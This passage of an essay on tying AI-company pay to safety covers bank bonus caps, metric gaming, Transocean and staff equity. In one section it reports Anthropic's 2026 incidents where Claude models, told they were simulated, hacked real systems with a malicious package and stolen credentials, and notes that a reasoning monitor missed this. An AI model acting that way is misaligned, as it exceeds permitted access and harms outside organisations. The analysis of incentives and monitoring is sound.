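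Cole and colleagues also tested something close to clawback. They gave officers 200 rupees (about $4.50) at the start of a session and took money back for bad decisions. Effort rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant, and the effect on profit was modest. Because the sum was so small, the result is weak evidence of how someone would react to losing a year's pay.

The Bank of England tested a bonus cap and malus directly in a laboratory experiment. In *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?*, Harris, Mercieca and colleagues (2019) asked volunteers to choose from six investments, first with an imaginary inheritance and then on behalf of an imaginary bank. They randomly assigned each volunteer one of three bonuses for the bank task. The first rose in proportion to any profit, the second did the same up to a cap, and the third, the malus, paid only if the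 investment also avoided failure in the next period.

Volunteers with the uncapped, immediate bonus took more risk than they had with the inheritance. Volunteers whose bonus was subject to a cap or malus took less risk than the uncapped group. When the bonus then depended on reaching a high target, all three groups took more risk and the differences between them were no longer statistically significant.

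That last result is the most worrying for model releases. The deadline in a launch bonus is also a target, and a cap or malus may do as little to counter it as clawback did in the earlier example.

The volunteers could also do arithmetic problems to uncover more investments to choose from. *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choices*, by Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, reports how many did not try any.

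| Bonus | Average problems attempted | Volunteers who attempted none |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to profit | 11.5 | 8.8% |
| Capped | 8.8 | 19.3% |
| With malus | 10.3 | 6.8% |

So the bonus cap may have made people less willing to look for a better option, while malus did not clearly have that effect. This is a reason to prefer malus for a safety team, because its work is largely searching.

In a second experiment, with 253 participants, Harris, Tanaka and Soane linked bonuses to how well each person did compared with their peers. People took more risk, and both the cap and malus became much less effective. They took less risk when the bonus also required their team to avoid a loss.

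### When the EU imposed a cap and the UK removed it

Colonnello and colleagues studied the introduction of the EU bonus cap at 45 large banks in 14 countries between 2010 and 2016. They compared executives whose contracts broke the new limit with those whose contracts already met it. Koetter's summary in *Study on Europe's top bankers* gives the number of board members as 130.

Banks raised the affected executives' fixed pay and lowered their maximum bonuses, leaving expected total pay about the same. Departures rose mainly among chief executives of poorly performing banks, although banks had warned that their best managers would leave. The performance measures used to set bonuses did not change.

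Risk did not fall, and several measures of it rose. Koetter compares the higher fixed pay to insurance, because executives receive it even if their gambles fail. In the published version of the study, *Compensation Regulation in Banking*, Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2023) are more careful and call their evidence on risk "only suggestive". The banks that had paid the largest bonuses differed from the others in many ways, and Europe's debt crisis and new capital rules affected the banks in the same years.

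The UK's removal of the cap allows a test in the opposite direction. Four researchers at the University of Houston, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, compared British banks with EU banks still subject to the cap. Total pay for top managers at British banks rose by about 17% in 2024, or $2.43 million each, almost entirely through variable pay. The researchers found no significant increase in credit risk or in the risk of extreme losses. But British banks borrowed more, and their share prices became more sensitive to movements in the whole market.

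Market sensitivity therefore rose both when the EU imposed the cap and when the UK removed it. Neither a simple theory in which bonuses cause risk nor Koetter's insurance theory can explain both results. More likely, the cap had a small effect that other events easily obscured. The British data also cover at most two years, which is too short to reveal many rare disasters.

Removing the cap did not make British banks more valuable to shareholders, perhaps because the banks then bid against each other for the same managers. When the cap ended after nearly ten years, the banks that had relied most on bonuses in 2013 soon increased their ratio of variable to fixed pay, by almost three times as much as the others.

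Direct evidence on deferral at real banks is scarcer but somewhat more encouraging. Colonnello and colleagues cite work by Kleymenova and Tuna on a UK rule that made banks defer pay and release it only if performance held up. The rule contributed to a fall in the risk that banks posed to the financial system, but may have made it harder for them to keep their chief executives. Unlike the deferral that Jokivuolle and colleagues modelled, the UK rule meant that bankers could lose their deferred pay.

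### Why clawback is harder than malus

Unlike malus, clawback means recovering money that the employee may already have spent. Harris and colleagues reported in 2019 that the rules for UK banks allowed clawback for seven to ten years after an award. On the earlier exponential assumption, 90% of harm would surface within seven years, but recovering the bonus could still be difficult.

Because bonuses are taxed, a manager who has to repay one in full can end up worse off than if they had never received it. A manager who paid 40% tax on a $200,000 bonus received $120,000. If the company demands the full $200,000, the manager loses $80,000 unless the tax authority refunds the tax. If it demands only the $120,000, the clawback is weaker than the contract suggests. A court may also treat a paid bonus as wages that the company has no right to take back, depending on local employment law and the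 wording of the contract.

Proving fault is harder still. A company that claws back pay only for misconduct can't do so for honest misjudgements, but if it claws back pay after any serious incident, it punishes careful people who were unlucky. In either case, the dispute may come years after the decision, when colleagues have left and nobody remembers exactly how people interpreted the test results.

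The board then has to act, but it may worry that demanding a bonus back would look like an admission of fault in other lawsuits or drive away staff the company needs. Directors who approved the decision have even less reason to start an inquiry. The PRA expects banks to consider cutting the pay of managers further up the chain after a bad outcome, but it lets banks decide how serious an incident must be before they investigate who was responsible. It refused requests for more detailed guidance, saying that banks needed flexibility to respond.

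An AI company could easily copy some of the UK's rules for banks. Banks should stop all of an employee's awards from vesting during an investigation that could lead to a cut. They may also cut awards from years other than the one in which the failure happened. Both rules leave more unvested pay available to cut, which reduces the need for clawback. A rival can still undo malus by compensating a recruit for whatever they forfeit, which matters in an industry that competes hard for researchers.

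### How much of this applies to AI companies

Lending gives quick and frequent feedback. More than 90% of the defaults in the Indian lender's portfolio came within five months, and an officer who approves hundreds of loans soon has a record long enough to tell good judgement from luck. An AI company makes far fewer major releases. Suppose it makes four a year and, as in the earlier launch-bonus example, each careless release has a 2% chance of a serious incident and each careful one 0.5%. After four years, a team that was careless in all sixteen releases would still have a 72% chance of a clean record, even if every incident surfaced immediately.

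The rarity of incidents also makes it very expensive to reward care through outcomes alone. In the example based on Inderst and Opp's theory, a careless release always caused an incident. If it did so only 5% of the time, every bonus would have to be twenty times as large, and the cheapest would cost the company about $3.1 million instead of $153,000. Waiting longer to pay would not help, because a careless release would usually never cause an incident.

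Malus would also often penalize careful teams. If half of all teams were careful and half careless, about 22% of the teams that had an incident within the four years would be careful ones. AI companies therefore have more reason than banks to examine how a team reached its decision, rather than punish it for the outcome alone.

Some harm from AI will surface quickly. Criminals may use a new model to break into computer systems within days of its release, when a bonus deferred for a year could still be withheld. Deferral is likely to work much better against this kind of misuse than against harm that builds up slowly or happens once in a generation.

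Responsibility for a release is also more widely shared than in lending, where one officer approves or rejects a loan. Evaluators, an advisory panel and the chief executive may all contribute to the decision. UK banks have to record what each senior manager is responsible for, which makes it easier to decide whose pay to cut. An AI company could do the same for each release, for example by naming the person who decided that testing was sufficient. Harris and colleagues' result on team losses suggests that a shared penalty can also reduce risk. But their participants could not hide a loss, whereas an AI team might be able to hide a failed test, and a shared penalty would give every member a reason to do so.

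Most bank rules on deferral cover bonuses, which are a large part of a banker's pay. At AI companies, equity matters far more than bonuses. Someone with $6 million of OpenAI shares is unlikely to change their mind about a release because the company defers $80,000 of a $200,000 bonus. To have a similar effect, an AI company would have to defer equity or make staff hold their shares for several years after a release.

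Putting a lot of staff's own money at risk for a long time may not prevent a risky release if they sincerely believe the model is safe. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that banks did worse during the financial crisis if their chief executives' interests had been more closely tied to those of shareholders beforehand. According to Colonnello and colleagues, those chief executives kept their shares and suffered large losses. They led their banks into the crisis despite having so much at stake, probably because they thought the investments were good.

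A bank-style cap would affect AI companies unevenly. Dario Amodei's equity for 2025 was about twenty times his salary at Anthropic, far above the EU's 200% limit if regulators counted equity as variable pay. At OpenAI's British subsidiary, share awards were 1.9 times salaries, so the average employee would be just within that limit, which requires shareholders' approval. Companies could respond as European banks did, by raising salaries. Staff pay would then depend less on the share price after a release, but less of it would be subject to malus.

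The evidence on caps is less useful for launch bonuses. In Jokivuolle and colleagues' model, a cap works by cutting off the reward for exceptional profits, but a launch bonus is usually a fixed sum with no such reward to remove. A cap would only make the bonus smaller, which would help, as would abolishing it.

Finally, the damage from a bank's bad decision often shows up in its own accounts, while much of the harm from an AI model may fall on people outside the company. UK banks must pay at least half of variable pay in shares or similar instruments, which lose value when the bank does badly. If criminals used an AI model to steal $5 billion from other companies and the developer's share price recovered within a month, staff with deferred shares would lose nothing. Deferred cash could work better if the malus terms covered serious harm to outsiders. UK banks already have to consider cutting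 pay after some failures that cost them no money, so such a clause would not differ greatly from existing practice.

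## Can pay be tied to safety results without being gamed?

To tie pay to safety, a company has to assess how safe the work was. It could use a formula, such as a count of incidents, or ask people to judge. Under either system, staff soon learn what raises their pay, including some things that don't improve safety.

### When paying for one task harms another

Economists call this the multitask problem. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argue that many employees receive a fixed wage, even when their employer has good measures of their output, because most jobs contain several tasks and some are much easier to measure than others. A bonus makes people work harder, but it also draws their attention towards whatever earns it. Critics of paying teachers by test results feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and writing skills to drill the basics that appear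 in tests. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina raised her rating by giving her students the test answers.

Suppose an evaluator at an AI company divides the week between running planned tests, which the company can count, and searching for dangers nobody has thought of, which it cannot. The evaluator is content to work 40 hours for a salary and does not mind how they divide the time. Both kinds of work have diminishing returns, so *a* hours of planned tests and *b* hours of searching are worth this much to the company:

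$1,000 × (√*a* + √*b*)

| Pay | Hours on planned tests | Hours on searching | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary only | 20 | 20 | $8,900 |
| Salary and a bonus for each planned test | 50 | 0 | $7,100 |
| Salary and equal bonuses for both tasks, if the company could measure both | 25 | 25 | $10,000 |

The bonus for planned tests makes the evaluator work ten hours longer, yet the company gets less value, even before subtracting the bonus. A conscientious evaluator would still do some searching, but would lose money by doing it.

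Equal bonuses would solve the problem if the company could measure both tasks well. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, imperfect measurement has a price. With one measured task, the company and the employee together gain:

value of the work − cost of effort − ½*r*α²σ²

Here α is the bonus rate, *r* is the employee's dislike of risk, and σ² is the variance of the error in the measure. The last term is the cost of making someone's income depend on luck. If the measure of searching is very noisy, rewarding searching becomes too expensive, and the company does better to weaken the bonus for planned tests as well. In some cases it does best to pay no bonus at all, even though the tests are easy to count.

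In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a company can also encourage a task without measuring it by no longer rewarding whatever competes with it. Ending a launch bonus, for example, makes careful testing more attractive. They also recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with stronger incentives in the first. An AI company could pay one engineer a bonus for keeping a service running, and pay only a salary to the person who looks for unknown dangers.

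This argument for weak incentives doesn't fully apply to frontier AI companies, because many of their staff already hold large amounts of equity, which rewards growth. If safety is left out of their pay, their incentives still favor growth, unlike the balanced incentives of the evaluator on a plain salary. A company that will not reduce its staff's equity therefore has a stronger reason to pay for safety, even with an imperfect measure.

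### What a clean record reveals

Serious harm is the most important outcome, but it is too rare to be a good measure. At the incident risks used earlier, 2% per release for a careless team and 0.5% for a careful one, a bonus for ten releases without an incident would go to the careless team 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰) and to the careful team 95% of the time (0.995¹⁰). A board that initially thought a team equally likely to be careless or careful should be only 54% confident that it is careful after ten clean releases.

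Waiting for more releases helps very slowly. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1%, a team needs *n* clean releases, where:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This takes 299 releases, or about 75 years at four major releases a year. A company that required 149 clean releases would catch 95% of careless teams, but more than half of careful teams would also have an incident in that time.

Companies therefore look for measures that produce results more often.

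### Six measures and how staff could game them

| Measure | Attraction | How staff could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents and near misses | Near misses are more common than disasters | Leave them unreported, or describe them as something milder |
| Evaluation scores | They arrive before release | Train the model on the test, or stop probing once the score looks good |
| Completion of planned tests | It is easy to check | Plan few tests, or rush through them |
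| Time to fix faults | It rewards quick repairs | Open the case late, close it early, or fix the easiest faults first |
| Outside assessors' findings | Staff do not mark their own work | Limit the assessors' access, or hire lenient ones |
| A board committee's judgement | It can cover events that no formula foresaw | Lobby the committee, or show it a flattering summary |

Near-miss counts are especially hard to interpret because a higher count can mean more danger or more honest reporting. Suppose a team has 40 near misses one year and reports a quarter of them, then has 30 the next year and reports 60%. Its reported count rises from 10 to 18, so a bonus for a low count would penalize the team even though it had fewer near misses and reported a larger share of them.

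The risk of gaming evaluation scores depends on what the test measures. A model that scores low on a dangerous ability looks safer, and an evaluator can produce a low score without falsifying anything, simply by giving the model poor tools.

A completion target, such as a bonus for finishing safety tests, may reward tests that could not have found anything. Pay consultants have noticed a similar problem with bonuses for deploying AI. Haggerty (2026), in *AI in Incentive Plans*, warns that these may reward the rollout of tools that nobody meaningfully uses.

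### What the measures would have recorded at Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfigured environment from an outside partner, Irregular, had left them connected. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's infrastructure.

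The first incident happened in January and the next in April. Nobody at Anthropic noticed until late July, when OpenAI disclosed a similar event and Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs in response. The two victims it had managed to reach by the end of that month had not noticed either. The review found three incidents but missed the one from January, which Anthropic discovered in August while gathering records for METR, the outside evaluator. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

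Anthropic has not disclosed any pay that depended on these tests. The table shows what each measure would have recorded if it had.

| Measure | Record | When | Whose pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | None, then three, then four | July and August | Perhaps the testing team, although a contractor supplied the environment |
| Evaluation scores | No warning of misbehaviour this severe | Before the models' release | Nobody's at first, then perhaps the training team's |
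| Completion of planned tests | Tests completed | As each run ended | Nobody's |
| Time to fix faults | Tests stopped within a day, or after about six months | July | Depends on whether the clock starts at discovery or in January |
| Outside assessors' findings | Nothing until METR began work | After the disclosure in July | Depends on METR's findings |
| A board committee's judgement | A testing failure, later a fault in the models as well | July, then September | The testing team's, then the training team's |

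A bonus for a clean first half of 2026 would have paid out in full at the end of June, even though at least two of the incidents had already happened. A bonus for completed tests would have been worse, because the runs in which Claude attacked real companies would have counted towards the target.

Even the count depends on how an incident is defined. Anthropic counts four incidents, but one of them consisted of four separate runs against the same company, so a formula based on runs would give seven. A team with a bonus at stake would have reason to argue for the smaller number.

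A bonus for having few incidents would also have penalised the search that found them. Anthropic chose to look for incidents, and its second search covered thousands of times as many records as the first. A manager who would lose money for each incident found might have stopped after the first search.

Deciding whose pay to cut became harder as Anthropic learned more about the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models act as their developers intend. By September it had concluded that the models' behavior was also at fault, because they had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their task recklessly. If a committee had cut the testing team's pay in August, it might have wanted to reverse part of the cut a month later.

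A model's output can also make a safety measure inaccurate. Anthropic tried out a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A safety score based on this monitor would have been wrong even if every employee had been honest.

Anthropic has since built tests that imitate the incidents. In one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models behaved in similar ways about 30% of the time. A bonus for lower scores would reward that improvement, perhaps rightly. But Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply outside a simulation, and a team that trained directly against this test could lower the score without making the model any safer elsewhere.

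### Transocean's safety bonus in 2010

In offshore drilling, a bonus formula based partly on safety failed to reflect a disaster. Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people and starting a huge oil spill. Safety made up a quarter of the bonus formula for Transocean's executives that year.

According to Transocean's *Form 10-K/A*, an amended annual report, half of the safety score came from the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours of work. The other half came from a severity rate, which gave each incident points for the harm it could have caused, from 1 for minor first aid to 30 for a death.

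| Measure | Target | Result in 2010 | Payout under the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury rate | 0.73 | 0.74 | 95.2% of target |
| Severity rate | 38.0 | 35.4 | 134.8% of target |
| Both together | | | 115% of target |

Executives would therefore have earned more than their target safety bonus in a year when nine Transocean employees died. Transocean's published method counted the deaths but gave them little weight, although Barr (2011) wrote in *Bonuses come first at Transocean* that the statistics ignored them. The injury rate treats a death as one incident, like a cut that needs stitches. Transocean's staff worked 40.4 million hours in 2010, so a rate of 0.74 means about 149 incidents, of which nine deaths would be 6%. At 30 points each, the deaths would make up less than 4% of the year's 7,133 severity points. Neither measure included the damage from the oil.

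An AI company's scheme could easily have the same fault. If it gave 1 point to each harmful answer from a chatbot and 30 to a successful attack on a power grid, a small drop in harmful answers would outweigh the attack.

The severity rate also left room for gaming, because the managers responsible for a rig assigned the points for its incidents. Transocean reviewed their scores, and there is no evidence that they cheated. But the company had also changed how it calculated the rate, which affected its claim that 2010 was its "best year in safety performance". It had originally given 2008 a rate of 34.0, better than the rate for 2010, but the new method would have raised the 2008 figure to 43.5. According to correspondence that Transocean published, the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked the company to explain the basis for the claim and to disclose its figures on deaths.

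Those figures show the injury rate and the number of deaths moving in opposite directions.

| Year | Injury rate | Deaths | Committee's decision on executives' bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.86 | 2 | No safety payout; an average of 87.4% of target overall |
| 2009 | 0.77 | 4 | No bonus at all |
| 2010 | 0.74 | 9 | Safety at 67.4% of target; 44.8% overall |

Workers hiding minor injuries could produce this pattern, since deaths are much harder to hide. A real improvement in everyday safety could also produce it, because the precautions that prevent falls and cuts do little to prevent a well blowout. Three years of data from one company are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

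Wider research on injury bonuses is also inconclusive. A 2012 review by the US Government Accountability Office found only six studies that assessed safety incentive programmes. Two examined whether the programmes affected injury reporting, and neither found an effect. However, several experts told the office that rewarding low injury rates could discourage workers from reporting injuries. A better test would compare reported injuries with a record the employer does not control, such as hospital visits. AI companies could similarly compare the incidents their staff report with those that outsiders discover.

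### Microsoft, Boeing and the AI developers

Microsoft first tied executive pay to security in the financial year that ended in June 2025, according to GeekWire (2025). Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025) reports that security had a 10% weight in the cash bonus of Satya Nadella, the chief executive. Financial results had a 70% weight, and the board's assessments of products and culture made up the rest.

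The board scored Nadella's work on security at 140% of target, out of a possible 200%. His target bonus was $7.5 million, and security earned him about $1.05 million. His share award had a target value of $50 million and depended on revenue growth and returns to shareholders, not on security. A score of zero for security would have cost him only about 1% of his total pay.

The board's published reasons mostly describe effort and progress. For example, Microsoft had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on a security programme and had helped more than 700 rural hospitals with cybersecurity. The reasons do not include the number of breaches or the harm they caused, though they may still be good reasons. Nadella's total pay fell to $90.6 million the following year. Multiplayer.it's *Il calo di Xbox frena il compenso di Satya Nadella* attributes the missed part of his bonus to falling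 revenue from Xbox, Microsoft's games business.

After a panel blew off one of its aircraft in January 2024, Boeing decided to base 60% of annual bonuses in its commercial aircraft division on safety and quality, The Wall Street Journal reported that March. Financial results had previously determined 75%. The new weight is large enough for staff to notice, but it also makes any fault in the measures more damaging. If a team can improve its quality score by recording fewer defects, doing so adds six times as much to its bonus at a 60% weight as at 10%.

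Companies have shown more interest in paying executives to use AI than in paying them to make it safe. Cockle and Haggerty (2026) reviewed about 2,500 companies in *What AI Incentives Reveal About a Company's Strategy* and found 65 that included AI in executives' incentives. Only about nine of those used an explicit AI measure, such as how widely staff had adopted AI. Haggerty mentions one company where an executive's goals include managing the risks of AI. For companies that build frontier models, Cockle and Haggerty suggest measures such as technical progress and platform performance, and do not mention safety.

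No frontier AI company is known to have published a bonus formula that rewards safe releases. The closest example is Microsoft, which told all its employees in August 2024 that managers would consider their security work in performance reviews, according to a staff memo published by The Verge. The policy covers the engineers who make most of the small choices. But it concerns security, and a product that is secure against intruders can still help its users do harm.

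### Formula or judgement?

Transocean's experience is a strong argument for letting people overrule a formula. After the explosion, the committee accepted the chief executive's recommendation to pay nothing for the injury rate. It kept the payout for the severity rate, which left the safety bonus at 67.4% of target.

The same committee's record also shows how erratic judgement can be. The committee withheld the executives' whole bonus after four deaths in 2009, but less than half of the safety portion after nine deaths and a huge oil spill in 2010. Because cash flow and the cost of new rigs both scored zero in 2010, safety provided more than a third of the executives' bonuses that year. For Steven Newman, the chief executive, that was about $141,000 of the $374,062 total reported in Claims Journal's *Transocean Executives Get Safety Bonuses Despite Gulf Oil Spill Deaths* (2011). The executives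 later announced that they would give their safety bonuses to the victims' families, apparently because of public anger. SkyTruth's *Transocean Donates Bonuses to Victim’s Families* (2011) put the total at $250,000.

Boards can also be generous when they score executives by judgement. All five of Microsoft's top executives scored between 140% and 157% on the part of the bonus that the board or its committee judged, compared with 117% on the part based on financial results. They may have earned those scores, but a board that works closely with its executives and wants to keep them has little incentive to give low ones, and shareholders cannot easily check its reasoning.

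The advantage of a formula is that the company commits to it before anyone knows the result. A useful compromise is to let the committee reduce the formula's payout freely but raise it only if it publishes its reasons. This would still have allowed Transocean's cuts, and it would make it harder to excuse a popular team after a bad release. It would not help if the committee never learned of the problem, so the company also needs a way for problems to be reported.

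### Rewarding reports, process and outside scrutiny

To discourage staff from hiding incidents, a company can let them keep most of their bonus if they report an incident promptly. This is safer than paying a fixed reward for each report, which would probably bring in many trivial reports and, in the worst case, might lead staff to create faults to report.

By the earlier calculation for knock-out conditions, a manager who reports an incident must keep a share of the bonus at least as large as the chance of getting away with hiding it, unless concealment carries an extra penalty. With a $200,000 bonus and a one-in-five chance of discovery, the manager would have to keep $160,000. The company could then take away at most $40,000 for the incident itself, which is a weak deterrent. If regular searches raised the chance of discovery to four in five, the company could take away $160,000, and hiding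 the incident would still not pay better on average. Spending money on finding incidents therefore lets a company impose larger penalties without encouraging people to hide them.

In responding to its four incidents, Anthropic cited a "blameless postmortem culture", in which people can explain their mistakes without fear of punishment. An automatic pay cut for each incident would be hard to combine with such a culture, because the people who know most about a failure are often those who contributed to it. A company could instead cut pay only for concealment or for ignoring a known danger.

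Another approach is to pay for the quality of the process. For example, a company can ask whether the team decided in advance what result would stop the release, and whether anyone checked that the test environment was offline. It can ask this about every piece of work, so it learns about a team's habits much faster than it would from rare disasters.

Suppose careless teams skip a required check in 20% of their test records and careful teams in 5%. An independent reviewer picks 30 records at random, and the team passes if no more than three lack the check. About 94% of careful teams and 12% of careless ones would pass. The corresponding figures for ten releases without an incident were 95% and 82%, so reviewing 30 records in an afternoon could distinguish careful teams from careless ones far better than waiting two and a half years for incidents.

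Paying staff to complete safety checks only works if the checks test for the relevant danger. Before 2026, Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted targets. A team could have followed every written procedure without learning how its models would behave in such an exercise. Paying for process also brings back the multitask problem, because staff may complete the listed checks and look no further. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers often use rules instead of rewards when performance is hard to measure, which suggests a remedy. The company could require the basic checks before release, pay nothing extra for completing them, and leave evaluators enough time for open-ended work.

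Outsiders can reduce the conflict of interest in all these judgements. The January incident came to light because Anthropic was preparing records for METR, before METR had reached any conclusion, which suggests that the prospect of outside scrutiny can make a company check its own work more carefully. But outside firms can miss problems too. Irregular was independent of Anthropic and did not notice that its own environment was connected to the internet.

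Tying pay directly to an outside investigator's findings could make those findings less reliable. Anthropic has allowed its employees to share confidential information with METR, but they may speak less freely if an answer could cost a colleague $50,000. A company could separate the investigation from pay decisions by having a different outside panel decide whether the final report justifies a pay cut. The panel would know less about the work than managers do, but unlike them, it would not have to retain the engineers or explain a delay to investors.

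## Should staff who can stop a release hold company shares?

An outside panel can decide whose pay to cut after a bad release, but stopping one beforehand usually depends on someone inside the company who sees the danger and reports it. That person often owns company shares, which may lose value as a result. An evaluator with $6 million of shares, about four average annual awards at OpenAI, would lose $600,000 on paper if cancelling a release cut the company's value by 10%.

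Since 2024, some people concerned with AI safety have proposed that companies pay risk evaluators in cash. A cash salary is worth the same after a cancelled release, as long as the company survives and keeps the evaluator on. An evaluator paid in cash may still be afraid of annoying the manager who decides on raises.

Accountants who audit a listed American company may not own its shares, but internal auditors, who are employees like the evaluators at AI companies, face no such general ban. The experiment with Indian loan officers suggests that pay can affect how people see risk, since those who earned money for every approval rated applicants as safer. But a payment for each approval is a much more direct reward than a shareholding, so the effect of shares on evaluators could be smaller.

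### When a warning costs money

The main argument for letting evaluators keep their shares is that a warning then costs them money, which makes it what economists call a costly signal. A chief executive may take a warning more seriously from someone who stands to lose $600,000 by giving it. Holding shares may also help engineers see evaluators as ordinary colleagues rather than members of a rival "AI safety" camp.

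An invented example shows what the company might gain and lose. Suppose it plans 100 releases, of which ten are dangerous.

| Evaluator's pay | Warnings about the 10 dangerous releases | Warnings about the 90 safe releases | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 9 | 18 | 33% |
| Shares | 5 | 2 | 71% |

If the chief executive acts on every warning, an evaluator paid in cash prevents nine dangerous releases and one who holds shares prevents five, but the evaluator paid in cash also causes 16 more needless delays. Most of that evaluator's warnings are wrong, so if the chief executive ignores anyone who is wrong more than half the time, the evaluator paid in cash prevents nothing. Whether shares help therefore depends on whether the company's bigger problem is evaluators who keep quiet or leaders who ignore warnings.

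The example favors shares by assuming that they mainly discourage mistaken warnings. That would be true if evaluators were nearly certain about real dangers and unsure about false alarms, but with rare disasters they are usually unsure about both. A 5% chance of a catastrophe is a strong reason to delay a release, but an evaluator who thinks the model is probably fine may not give up $600,000 to report that risk. If shares discouraged warnings about real dangers and false alarms in the same proportion, there would be fewer warnings, and they would be no more credible.

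A more basic reply is that a company should respond to the evidence, not to how much the evaluator gave up to present it. If a model crosses a threshold that the company set in advance, the evaluator's finances are irrelevant. This reply is convincing where the rules are clear, but weaker where results are ambiguous and leaders have to decide how far to trust someone's judgement. Even then, asking a second evaluator to repeat the test seems a better way to check a warning than making the first one lose money by raising it.

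A more extreme idea is to pay evaluators nothing until a warning proves right, and then give them a huge prize. Only people with other income could take such a job. If the company cancelled the release because of the warning, people might never learn whether the warning was right.

### Who would get cash, and what it would cost

Paying 100 evaluators $1.5 million each in cash, instead of an average OpenAI share award, would cost $150 million a year. That is about 2% of what OpenAI spent buying shares from its staff in August 2026. Doing the same for 4,000 employees would cost $6 billion a year.

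The true cost is lower because the company can sell investors the shares it would have given away. In *Startup Equity*, jefftk recommends this for start-ups in general, partly because employees already depend on their company's success for their jobs. Hall and Murphy's finding that executives value options at well below their cost also supports paying cash. But evaluators who expect their company's shares to rise tenfold might demand much more cash than investors would pay for the shares.

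Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder. The narrowest definition would cover only the people who run the tests. But OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets company leaders approve or reject the advisory panel's recommendations, so under that definition the people who decide whether to act on a warning could still own shares. Altman is an exception because he has no OpenAI equity grant. The list of people covered would also need regular updating. OpenAI now regards its original framework, written mostly in 2023, as obsolete for models that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

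Switching to cash pay also doesn't remove the shares that people already own. An engineer with $6 million of shares who moves into evaluation would have to sell them or keep the conflict of interest. Requiring a sale could deter some of the best candidates, who know the models well because they helped to build them.

Another idea is "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turned out to be safe and hugely beneficial for the world. Suppose an evaluator has $1 million of ordinary shares, and a release would raise the company's value by 10% but might do great harm to outsiders at no cost to the company. The ordinary shares would gain $100,000 however likely the harm was. $1 million of windfall shares would instead be worth $1.1 million if the release went well and nothing if it did not, so the holder would be better off objecting if the probability of harm was above about 9%.

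That is an improvement, but 9% is still far too high a threshold for a catastrophe. Someone would also have to judge, perhaps decades later, whether AI had turned out well, and staff would bear the cost of waiting.

### Would staff revolt against a pause?

Evaluators are a small part of the workforce, and a company that follows their advice may face opposition from everyone else. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* examines what might happen if a company stopped developing more capable models until it could do so safely. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.)

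The people who build the most capable models often have the highest status and the longest records at the company. A pause could leave them without their usual work. They could leave for a rival that had not paused, or persuade colleagues to oppose the pause. The rival would then advance faster, perhaps into the same danger that prompted the pause. Leaders who foresee this have a strong reason never to pause, whatever the evaluators report.

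A fall in the share price makes it easier for staff to leave. Suppose the engineer in the earlier example has worked for a year and has 3,000 unvested RSUs worth $300,000. If a pause halves the share price, the engineer gives up only $150,000 by leaving, so a rival needs to offer only half as much to make up for the loss. A comment on the post recommends paying staff mainly in money that keeps its value when the company stops this work.

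The share price might fall less if the company kept selling its current models and improving its products during a pause. Commenters on *some thoughts on what would make me endorse an agi lab* distinguish this kind of pause from a complete halt. But one points out that share prices probably already reflect expected advances, so a pause would still disappoint investors, especially if rivals carried on.

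Most of the workforce might also notice little change. Another comment on the *Employee Incentives* post says that software companies often move people between very different teams, though they rarely reorganise their biggest teams. It adds that staff who run servers or clean data could carry on much as before. The hardest people to redeploy would be a fairly small group of researchers, many of whom may already have ideas for safety projects.

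### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's staff showed their power in November 2023, after the board fired Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. The company was then worth more than $80 billion. Altman returned five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, "who held valuable equity", according to TIME.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Investors were also preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed. Many employees therefore had a clear financial reason to want Altman back.

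The employees also had other reasons to sign. The board had explained very little, many employees were loyal to Altman, and some feared that the company and its mission would fall apart. The pressure to sign must also have grown as more colleagues did so. If money had been the main motive, employees with more shares to sell should have been more likely to sign, but this is hard to test because over 90% signed. Many had joined recently and probably had few shares to sell, although they could still hope to profit later.

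The episode is also a poor test of how staff would react to a pause, because the board had not announced one. It is much better evidence of employees' bargaining power, since they had jobs waiting elsewhere and helped to reverse the board's decision in less than a week.

By 2026 researchers were using the same power to demand caution. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes highly paid researchers challenging executives at OpenAI and other companies. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety to keep the best researchers. More than 1,000 industry employees had backed a petition called "pacing the frontier".

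Staff give up far less by signing a petition than by accepting a pause that halves the value of their shares. They may also be more willing to support a slowdown that applies to every company, since their own company would not lose customers to a rival. According to thezvi, Anthropic's position is that the whole industry would have to slow down together. But leaders who worry about losing researchers over a pause now also have to worry about losing them over a reckless release.

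### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

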